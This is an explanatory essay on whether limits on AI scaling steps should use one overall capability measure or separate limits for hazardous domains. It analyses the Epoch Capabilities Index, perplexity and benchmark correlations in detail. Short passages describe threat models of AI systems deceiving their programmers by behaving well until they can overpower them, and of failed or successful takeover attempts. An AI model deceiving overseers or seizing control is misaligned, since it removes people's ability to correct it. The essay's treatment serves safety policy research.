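# When a small overall gain in AI capability hides a large gain in one dangerous domain

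## Why the size of a capability step matters, and why it is hard to state

AI companies build their most advanced systems in series, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, and each new model can usually do more than the one before it. A scaling step is the increase in capability from one system to its successor. One proposal for developing advanced AI safely is to keep scaling steps small, so that every new system closely resembles the last and people can survive and correct whatever goes wrong with it. A step limit is a rule that sets how large a scaling step can be before the developer has to run new tests or add safeguards.

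A step limit needs a measure of how large a step is. Researchers often sum up a model's ability in one overall score, which can rise modestly while skill in one field rises sharply. This matters most in the hazardous domains, the fields where high capability could cause mass harm. The main ones are offensive cyber (breaking into and damaging computer systems), biology (where the fear is of engineered pathogens) and automated AI research (where AI systems speed up the building of stronger ones).

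There are three main views on how to deal with this. Some people think a single overall measure is enough because a model's skills tend to rise together. Others think each hazardous domain needs its own step limit. A third group would replace step limits with danger thresholds, which are fixed levels of capability in a domain at which stronger safeguards become mandatory, no matter how small the last step was.

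### The argument for small steps

The argument starts from failures that nobody could correct. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment is the work of making an AI system act as its builders intend. The critical try is the first time someone runs a system so capable that it would kill everyone if its alignment had failed. Yudkowsky grants that people can learn all sorts of things from weaker systems beforehand. But past that point, he wrote, "we can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors", so the trial and error that engineering normally depends on ends.

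The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) that any action is a critical try if it rests on an assumption that would bring disaster if false. Drinking from a newly bought bottle of water is a critical try with respect to poison, but nobody worries about it because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get very hard things right the first time. They landed on the moon by first working in settings where less was at stake, but which were similar enough to teach them what they needed. On Carlsmith's reading, much of the worry about AI comes down to whether such settings exist, so that people can learn enough from weaker systems to be confident about a much stronger one. He adds that people will not necessarily know when the critical try is happening.

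The LessWrong essay *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* argues that every technical plan for aligning superhuman AI works on a stand-in for the real problem and hopes that the lessons carry over. Developers can improve the odds by finding lessons that are more likely to carry over or by narrowing the gap between the stand-in and the real problem. Smaller scaling steps narrow that gap. The goal is to let developers test even superhuman models "in a bounded and survivable way". The essay acknowledges that big mistakes could still be fatal and that most of its suggestions would require political and economic competition around AI to ease first.

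Some people also hope that AI systems will do much of this work themselves. The post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AI systems about as capable as people might begin by building a slightly more capable successor that people can still trust. Repeating this step enough times would lead to very capable systems without anyone having to align a machine vastly more capable than its builder.

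Developers have made a similar case for releasing models early and often, which they call iterative deployment. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) said the company would deploy less powerful versions of the technology first, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) It also said that it may at some point be important for the most advanced efforts to limit how fast they increase the computing power used to create new models. That comes close to a limit on the size of a capability step, but the same increase in computing power may produce a larger or smaller gain in capability.

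By 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and held that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. It also cautioned that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, complained that the post subtly tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Iterative deployment and a step limit both favour learning from each system in turn, but they can conflict because only a step limit obliges the developer to stop and check before going on.

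It is also easy to confuse a small step with a predictable one. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* noted that forecasters call progress continuous when a new observation fits the trend in past data. Trends can be steep, and predicting a dangerous situation does not make it less dangerous. A new model may fall exactly on the trend line and still differ so much from its predecessor that the old safety lessons no longer hold.

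### Whether small steps give more than one try

Critics doubt that gradual progress removes the critical try. The dispute resumed over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Clara Collier, who had criticised the book, suggested in the discussion under *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the crux was whether gradual progress gives people more than one try. She thinks it may, because AI systems could exceed human experts across a very wide range of ability and still be unable to take over the world single-handed. In her view, much depends on how people respond while systems are in that range. *Contra Collier on IABIED* argues instead that a weaker system's failed takeover attempt might teach people something, but would give them no real experience of a system that could succeed.

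Yudkowsky's essay makes the more worrying version of this objection. He argues that some problems may not appear at all at safe levels of capability. A system needs a certain sophistication to deceive its programmers by behaving well, and it may not be able to overpower them until it is already fully dangerous. If he is right, even a very small step could be fatal.

That limits what small steps can achieve, whatever measure developers use. It hardly justifies large steps, though, because they leave even fewer chances to notice a problem while it is mild. There is some evidence that researchers do get such chances. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reported that progress had been more incremental than some had feared, with several companies releasing successive versions, which lets researchers adjust their methods as they go.

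The small-steps argument also makes a less discussed assumption, that a small measured step means a small change in the system's dangerous capabilities. This holds only if equal rises in the score represent roughly equal rises in capability, and if skill in the hazardous domains changes roughly in line with the score. Neither condition is safe to assume.

### What a score can and cannot show

The usual way to measure an AI system is with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A mathematics benchmark might have a few hundred problems, and a model's score would be the share it solves. Benchmarks are good for ranking models, because a model that scores higher than another is probably better at the thing tested.

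Benchmarks are much better at showing which of two models is more capable than at showing by how much. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) explains the problem. Calling a new model a big leap or a small increment requires a scale on which every unit stands for the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius stands for the same change in temperature. Benchmark scores don't work this way. Someone who gets six answers out of ten on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets four. In some jobs, such as flying an aircraft on autopilot, nearly all of the value may lie in the last fraction of a per cent of reliability, while in others, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero could be transformative. A gain of five points can be trivial or enormous, depending on the task and on where in the range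 it falls.

One of Lewis's examples shows how much the size of a capability step depends on the scale used to measure it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. Measured in minutes, this step was larger than all the progress from the beginning of AI research to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, it was about 1.3, which is fast but far from unprecedented. If the horizon is instead based on tasks the model completes 80% of the time, the step shrinks to about 40% of all earlier progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, shows steady, incremental improvement over the years. A regulator who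 wanted to cap the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would first have had to choose among these measures.

The size of a step also depends on where a developer draws the line between one system and the next. Lewis imagines a company that holds a much stronger model in reserve and can either release it all at once or work up to it through a hundred small upgrades. He uses the example to show why ranking models is a poor way to measure progress, but it also applies to step limits. Each small upgrade would stay within a limit that the single release would exceed, even though the final model would be the same. Dividing a large step into small ones helps only if somebody tests each one and has time to act on the results. A sensible step limit would therefore measure from the last system that testers examined thoroughly, even if the developer has released others since.

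### Why capability has many dimensions

Even with a perfect scale for each skill, we would still have to decide how to combine them. A language model can write software, translate, prove theorems, plan a journey, explain a laboratory method and look for flaws in a computer network, and there is no natural way to weigh these skills against each other. Lewis observes that one can time a footballer's sprint, but overall ability is a messy composite of speed, vision, ball control and much else, and nobody can say how many times better a great player is than a good one. Similarly, whoever designs a measure of general ability has to choose how much weight to give mathematics against verbal skill.

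A school report shows how a small rise in an average can hide a large gain in one subject. A pupil takes ten subjects, and over the year the average mark rises from 60 to 64. Nine marks rise by one point each, while the chemistry mark rises by 31.

The arithmetic is general. Suppose an overall index is a weighted average of *n* skills, with weights that add up to one. Its rise from one model to the next is

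ΔI = w₁Δc₁ + w₂Δc₂ + … + wₙΔcₙ,

where Δc is the gain in a skill and w is the weight of that skill in the index. If a step limit allows the index to rise by at most L, a skill with weight w can rise by L/w while the others stand still. With a limit of 4 points and a weight of one tenth, that is 40 points. If the index contains no tests from a domain, and skill there does not show up in the other tests, the limit puts no cap on it at all. Epoch's index uses a more elaborate formula than an average, but any single number that sums up many skills leaves some room of this kind.

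A real model might not use all of that room. Lewis notes that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, as people do on mental tests. Yudkowsky argues that nobody can build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones, because the methods that work best for one problem carry over readily to others. Both points favour a single measure. But a correlation across many models may largely reflect newer and larger models being better at nearly everything, and it does not guarantee that the gain from one model to its successor is evenly spread.

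How widely a gain spreads across skills may depend largely on how it comes about. Developers train language models in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which gives it wide general knowledge. Post-training is everything that follows, including fine-tuning, in which the model learns from selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts chosen tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Better pre-training is likely to improve many skills at once, since the text covers so many subjects. Post-training gives the developer more control over which skills improve, although practice in one field may also help in others.

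In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that current training methods generally improve skills that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. He also writes that OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematical research with additional focus, but has chosen to put automated AI research and alignment research first. His account includes no published figures, so it does not show how large such differences are. It does indicate that a developer's priorities partly determine which capabilities improve most in a scaling step, and one of OpenAI's priorities, automated AI research, is itself a hazardous domain.

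Pachocki also says that an AI system could become very dangerous by surpassing people in enough respects, without matching them at everything. The LessWrong essay on steps in the dark describes a similar case, in which a company's next model has a "jagged" profile, strong in some skills and weak in others, and is probably superhuman in some key respect that would give it power. An overall score could easily make such a model look like a modest advance.

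## The case for one overall measure

People who favour a single overall measure can point out that leading language models have rarely been superhuman in one field and ordinary in the rest. A model that improves at mathematics has usually improved at programming, science questions and planning too. If skills in hacking and biology follow the same pattern, a cap on the overall measure also limits those dangerous skills, without a separate limit for each one.

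With a single measure, companies and governments would also have to agree on only one test and one limit, and an auditor would have only one result to check. An overall measure might also reflect progress towards a dangerous skill that separate limits miss because nobody thought to list it, provided that the skill improves along with the others.

The two main candidates for such a measure are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines benchmark results, and perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a basis for shared limits.

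### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built its index to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Benchmarks that could distinguish between models in 2020 are far too easy for current ones, and few people run new benchmarks on old models. Epoch borrowed item response theory from educational testing, which has a similar problem when pupils take exams of different difficulty.

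Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

predicted score = σ(a(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, measured by its ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope, a, sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as capability passes difficulty. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%.

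Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. For a model with an ECI of 150, C − D is 4.6, and the formula predicts a score of 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. For a model with an ECI of 140, it predicts 25% and 39%. Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

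Epoch estimates C, D and a together from the table of scores, looking for values that make the predicted scores match the real ones. A model gets a high C if it does well on benchmarks that most models fail, and a benchmark gets a high D if even strong models fail it. The method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each quantity, and Epoch reports the average with a 90% interval. Epoch then rescales the results to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power.

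The formula goes some way towards solving the problem of unequal units. If p is the predicted score, rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(C − D).

Each ECI point therefore multiplies the odds p / (1 − p) by the same factor, e^a, wherever the model starts. On ARC-AGI, ten points multiply the odds by about eight. Epoch AI explains that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But equal steps in ECI need not be equal steps in anything else people care about. When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. A limit of five points per model would thus have let the time horizon double with every release, and the formula does not show whether that is safe.

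The index is also difficult to use in a binding rule because Epoch refits all of it as new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. A step that was just within the limit in March could be just over it in June.

The second, more serious difficulty is that the formula has a single C for each model. If a model does far better on one benchmark than its C predicts, the fit can raise C a little but has to treat the rest of the difference as noise. A sharp gain in one hazardous domain would produce this pattern. Epoch acknowledges that highly specialised models may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field, and it publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cyber.

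### How closely skills move together

How much this matters depends on how often models depart from their predicted scores. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

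Epoch's categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so these figures do not directly show how closely scores in cyber or biology follow scores in other domains. The sample was also small, with 15 or 17 benchmarks (Epoch gives both numbers), and some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common.

Greg Burnham took a different approach in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that explains as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If every benchmark measured a separate skill, no single sum would explain much more of the variation than the others.

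The first component captured about half of the variance in the scores. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, ranging from 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a research mathematics benchmark. Burnham reads this component as general capability. The second component was only borderline significant, and the rest were small enough to be noise. However, Burnham had to fill gaps in the table with estimates from neighbouring data, which may have made the scores look more uniform than they are.

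The second component gave positive weight to tasks in which a model operates a computer or works through a long job, and negative weight to vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of Burnham's recognised the pattern as Claude. Five Claude models scored highest on it and five OpenAI models lowest, hence the name "Claudiness". Burnham thinks Anthropic probably did this on purpose, since it has concentrated on coding and on tasks that a model carries out by itself. The effect is small, but it further suggests that a developer's priorities shape what its models are good at.

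### Deep and contingent worlds

Burnham offers two explanations for why one component dominates. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes separate work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all of that work.

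At different times, AI has seemed to fit each of these worlds. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then overtook specialised systems on one language task after another. Burnham counts Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world. He gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, such as simulated work for particular industries, although training on such data might also improve other skills.

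Benchmark scores look much the same in the deep and contingent worlds, but a step limit would work very differently in each. In the deep world, a developer could not raise one dangerous skill sharply without raising the overall score. In the contingent world, skills rise together only as long as developers choose to improve everything at once, and a step limit would give them a reason to stop doing so. A company allowed to gain four points before the next round of tests might well use them on whatever skill is most valuable to it. Past correlations come from a period with no step limit, so they are a poor guide to how companies would behave under one.

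One compromise is to use a few numbers instead of one. In 2026 researchers outside Epoch extended the index to four skill axes, which they named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (doing long tasks independently) and legacy question answering. Each model has four abilities, and each benchmark has four weights that set how much each ability counts towards the score. They also included human test-takers, who tend to find abstract puzzles easy and graduate science questions very hard. Many models show the reverse, so no single ranking can fit both patterns.

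The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than the single index did, which is evidence that one number leaves out real differences. But some of the improvement may come from the human test-takers, and only 6% of the possible scores existed. The fit also did not converge on one set of axes until the researchers added assumptions about which test-takers should outrank others, and even then four out of ten runs placed the human groups differently.

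For a step limit, the choice of axes matters more than their number. None of the four axes is specifically for cyber capability. The tests of hazardous biology and chemistry knowledge share an axis with general science and mathematics, so that axis's score could hide a jump in dangerous biology alone.

### Why correlated levels do not imply correlated steps

The correlations so far concern how capable models are at a given time, but a step limit concerns how much they gain. In this invented example, a developer releases five models and works on two skills in turn.

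| Model | Skill A | Skill B | Gain in A | Gain in B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 12 | 12 | 5 | 1 | 12 |

Both skills rise with every release, so they rank the models in the same order and their rank correlation is 1. The ordinary correlation between their levels is also high, at 0.90. But the correlation between their gains is −1, because a large gain in one skill always coincides with a small gain in the other. The average rises by three points with every release, so it does not show the large gains.

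Real models are unlikely to be this extreme, but Epoch warns that long time spans tend to raise the correlations in its figures. Its data on METR's time horizon run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will fall in the same order on almost any benchmark. Models released within a year of each other are a harder test, and Epoch notes that benchmarks may rank them differently.

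One way to reduce this problem is to remove the effect of time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) does this for 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks. It fits a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and keeps only how far each model scored above or below that line. Models that scored above the line on one benchmark still tended to do so on the others, though the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

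That is good evidence for a common factor that does not merely reflect the passage of time. It is weaker evidence that gains from one model to its successor rise together across benchmarks, because the 19 models came from several companies and differed greatly in size and quality. A small model will score below a flagship released in the same month on nearly every test, which produces a strong correlation even if each flagship's gains over its predecessor are concentrated in a few areas. A direct test, which Krakauer's analysis does not include, would compare every model with its own predecessor and correlate the gains across benchmarks.

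Krakauer also looked at separate periods, using four of the benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the following months, and 64% after models trained to reason at length arrived in September 2024. One would expect this decline if post-training has become the main source of progress. But the 64% figure is based on four models, too few to confirm a change, and a test distinguishes models less well as they approach the maximum score.

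He also found that, after he subtracted the common factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turned negative, with an average of −0.24. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the common factor, so each model's leftover scores must add up to nearly zero, and that alone produces an average of about −0.25. The negative average is therefore little evidence that models trade one skill for another. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate science still moved together (0.59), as did school arithmetic and short programming tasks (0.53). Skills seem to come in clusters beneath the general factor, and gains might well follow those clusters.

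### Perplexity as a common limit

The second candidate for an overall measure is how well a model predicts text after pre-training, before any post-training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers use this measure instead of benchmarks to compare their models.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability that it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text that the model did not see in training, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

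log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and perfect prediction would score 0, so lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to this score. OpenAI's test text is a fixed sample of its internal code.

Pachocki links particular log-perplexity values to particular abilities. For each value, the table adds the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token, which is e^(−log-perplexity).

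| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | above about 45% | transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
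| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

He argues that pre-training creates broad latent abilities, which prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw out, and that new and surprising skills mostly come from better prediction. OpenAI did not know beforehand that strong cyber and mathematical skills would appear at these values, and he does not know what will appear next. He therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity "and other measurements". They would promise not to cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits would follow.

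Each limit in this scheme is a fixed level, but the distance between one limit and the next works as a step limit. The scheme also has an advantage over benchmarks, which soon become too easy. Pachocki expects perplexity to stay informative even if AI systems take over much of the research on pre-training, a change he thinks could bring a sudden run of advances as early as 2027. Because the scheme does not depend on a list of known dangers, it could also slow developers down before anyone knew what to test for.

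His mathematical example also gives reason to worry about small changes in an overall number. He writes that the groundbreaking results began when OpenAI switched to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. In the table, going from 0.8 to 0.76 raises the typical probability by only about two percentage points. If a change of about that size can bring a sudden leap in mathematics, it might do the same in cyber or biology. A limit could prevent this only if someone knew in advance where the leap would come. Eliezer Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where.

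Pachocki concedes four weaknesses in perplexity as a measure. Developers use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It does not reflect advances outside pre-training, including step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, since some of any text is unpredictable.

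Steps of equal size are hard to define when the floor is unknown. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove a fifth of the avoidable error, while a fall from 0.70 to 0.66 would remove two fifths. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. If so, a step limit fixed in these units would become looser as models became more capable.

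### How others received the proposal

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR described perplexity as "a natural metric to track and create limits around" under many possible schemes for pacing AI. A colleague of hers, who posts as Tenobrus, was less sure that perplexity was the right metric but thought limiting it would be much better than limiting computing power, because much recent progress has come from using that power more efficiently.

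In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) collected these replies and welcomed perplexity as one measure among several, but objected that it misses "at least half the picture". GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's chart, though they came almost three years apart. He concluded that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3, with a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

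A limit on perplexity alone would have treated the period from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 as almost no step, even though the models became vastly more useful. This is the most damaging evidence against using perplexity as the only measure of a step. Pachocki could answer that post-training merely drew out abilities that GPT-4 already had in latent form. But safety testers have to assess what a system can do now, and on his account they could not have predicted the later abilities from GPT-4's score. His proposal therefore depends heavily on the words "and other measurements".

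Mowshowitz also questions whether lower perplexity caused the leap in mathematics. Nearly everything about AI models improves over time, so the two would have improved together anyway. The same problem affects the benchmark correlations.

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the chart's shape might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but possible, given how little test data OpenAI had. He also reports a concern about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. If the newer tokenizer cuts code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict. Later models would then look worse than they are, which could account for part of the flat stretch after GPT-4.

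Tokenizers cause more trouble when the models come from different companies. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each model's negative log probabilities add up to 90. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.90 per token, and one that uses 120 tokens scores 0.75. A shared limit of 0.80 would stop the second model and let the first continue.

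Microsoft showed that companies can make a fair comparison if they cooperate. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI work, reported that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test text, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission and used the same tokenizer, so the scores were comparable. For other companies, Suleyman suggested reporting bits per byte, which divides the total prediction error by the length of the text in bytes. That length is the same whichever tokenizer a model uses. He added that developers would also need different test texts, since Microsoft's access to OpenAI's was a special case.

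Perplexity is simple to calculate, but auditing it across the industry would require agreement on a neutral text that every company keeps out of its training data. That agreement may be hard to get. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questioned whether Anthropic and the developers of openly available models would accept a shared cap. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, but has not named a concrete metric to use instead. Such evaluations could have registered OpenAI's gains from post-training. But they produce many results, so anyone who wants a single limit still has to decide how much a large gain in one field should count.

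## The case for a separate limit in each hazardous domain

People who want separate limits would cap the gains in cyber, biology and automated AI research one by one. Their argument against a single limit runs as follows:

1. The harm a new model can do depends on its most dangerous skill, not on the mean of all its skills.
2. The mean can stay under its limit while one skill jumps.
3. Developers can cause such jumps, on purpose or as a side effect of training for something else.
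4. So a limit on the mean does not keep scaling steps survivable.

The claim about averages is arithmetic, but the claims about harm and about what developers can cause are empirical, and evidence could disprove them. Even if one limit is not enough, several limits work only if somebody picks the right domains and can measure capability in each.

### Whether harm depends on the most dangerous skill

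Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* gives the example of an expert who wants to build a biological weapon. This person needs only an AI system with powerful biological skills, not one that can do everything. The article argues that if progress stays uneven, the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

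However, most attacks take more than one skill. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) write that planning a biological attack or breaking into a computer system requires reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together. They add that a very uneven system may be less likely to escape human control, because it still needs people to fill the gaps in its abilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that some harmful outcomes don't require broad excellence, but that several moderate abilities may also be enough in a suitable workflow.

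Suppose an attack needs planning, coding and exploit development (turning a known software flaw into a working attack), each at a score of at least 60. A model scores 70 in planning, 75 in coding and 35 in exploit development. More planning or coding ability would not make the attack possible, but 25 more points in exploit development would. If exploit development were one of twenty equally weighted skills, that gain would raise the mean score by only 1.25 points.

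An attack is therefore limited by the weakest of the skills it needs. This still supports separate limits, but it also means that improvement in an ordinary skill can make a model dangerous. For example, a model that is excellent at exploits but poor at planning may become dangerous when its planning improves. A cyber limit would catch this only if the tests covered whole attacks. Some tests already do, such as cyber ranges, simulated networks where an AI agent has to find and carry out a full attack by itself.

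A very strong skill may also make up for a weak one. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which splits Epoch's index into four skills, tested this on benchmark scores. The version of its model that let strong skills compensate for weak ones worked best. A version that required every skill at once did not converge, and a mixture of the two made worse predictions. But this result may not apply to real attacks, where an attacker who fails at one essential step may gain nothing from doing the others well.

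The danger also depends on who uses the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an attacker's resources to a ladder. AI can add missing rungs, but a state laboratory starts much higher up than a novice. The same gain in biology might bring the laboratory to the gate and leave the novice far below it. CSIS concludes that an impressive skill is not automatically a dangerous capability. A limit on a domain should therefore cap progress towards specific harms, because general knowledge of the subject may not reflect that progress.

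### How much a mean can hide

The earlier formula for a hidden gain assumed that all the other skills stand still, but they usually improve too. Suppose a hazardous skill has weight *w* in an average and gains *J* points, while every other skill gains *g*. The average gain is

(1 − w)g + wJ = g + w(J − g).

If the step limit is *L*, the hazardous skill can gain as much as

J = g + (L − g) / w.

With 20 equally weighted domains, *w* is 0.05. If the other skills gain 1 point and the limit is 2, the hazardous skill can gain 1 + 1/0.05 = 21 points. The average then rises by exactly 2, so the developer has kept to the rule.

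The less a model's other skills improve, the more its hazardous skill can gain without pushing the model over the overall limit. If the other skills gain 1.9 points each, the hazardous skill can gain only 3.9, but if they each lose a point, it can gain 59.

Weights of this size are realistic. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes a score that weights ten cognitive abilities at 10% each. With the same limit and the same gain elsewhere, one ability could rise by 11 points. Once an ability reaches the level of a well-educated adult, further improvement adds nothing to the score. That makes sense for measuring how close AI is to human generality, but a step limit would need to count gains beyond that level.

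Switching to a geometric mean doesn't solve the problem. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses the same ten abilities and also calculates geometric means, by multiplying the scores together and taking a root. A geometric mean penalises weak skills, but it increases even less than an ordinary mean when one skill rises far above the rest. If ten skills all score 50 and one rises to 100, the ordinary mean increases to 55 and the geometric mean to only 53.6.

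### How little a cyber test can count in Epoch's index

The ECI has no published list of weights because it is not a simple average, but one can estimate them from the method that Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives for single-field indexes. For these indexes, Epoch holds each benchmark's slope *a* and difficulty *D* fixed and finds the capability *C* that minimizes the squared differences between predicted and observed scores.

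Suppose a model improves slightly at whatever one benchmark tests, as if its capability on that benchmark alone had risen by Δc. If its score there is *p*, the logistic curve gives a rise in the score of about

Δp = a p(1 − p) Δc.

The fit now moves *C* to reduce the new error. How far it moves depends on how strongly the predicted score responds to *C*, which is again a p(1 − p). The factor comes in twice, so the benchmark's weight in the overall score is approximately

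w = (a p(1 − p))² / Σ(a p(1 − p))²,

where the sum runs over all the benchmarks the model took. This is the same *w* as in the formula for the average. The approximation ignores a small term that Epoch adds to steady the fit.

The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0475 at a score of 95%, a ratio of about 5.3. Squaring that ratio gives about 28, so at equal slope a test at 50% counts about 28 times as much as a test at 95%. Tests with steeper slopes also count more. At a score of 50% on each, ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) counts about seven times as much as WeirdML (slope 0.08).

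Suppose a model scores 50% on 19 benchmarks and 95% on a twentieth, a cyber test, and all 20 have a slope of 0.1. The cyber test then has about 0.2% of the weight in the overall index, compared with 5% if all the benchmarks counted equally. Even if the next model got a perfect score on it, the index would rise by only about 0.02 points. An old hacking test can therefore add less to the overall score as models get better at hacking.

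These figures are calculated from Epoch's formula and are not results that Epoch reports. The formula for *w* holds only for small changes. The general ECI also now uses a Bayesian fit, in which Epoch AI assumes that scores near 0% or 100% contain less noise, so those scores count for more than they do under least squares. A similar rough calculation suggests that a test at 95% counts about a fifth as much as one at 50%, assuming the two tests are otherwise equally noisy.

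The general index also has very few cyber tests. Epoch says its pool contains "almost no cybersecurity benchmarks". Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, and only two are cyber tests by name. Cybench is a set of 40 competition tasks in which the model breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. ExploitBench tests whether the model can produce working attacks on 41 real flaws in a widely used JavaScript engine. None of the 59 is specifically a biosecurity test, although general science benchmarks include some biology.

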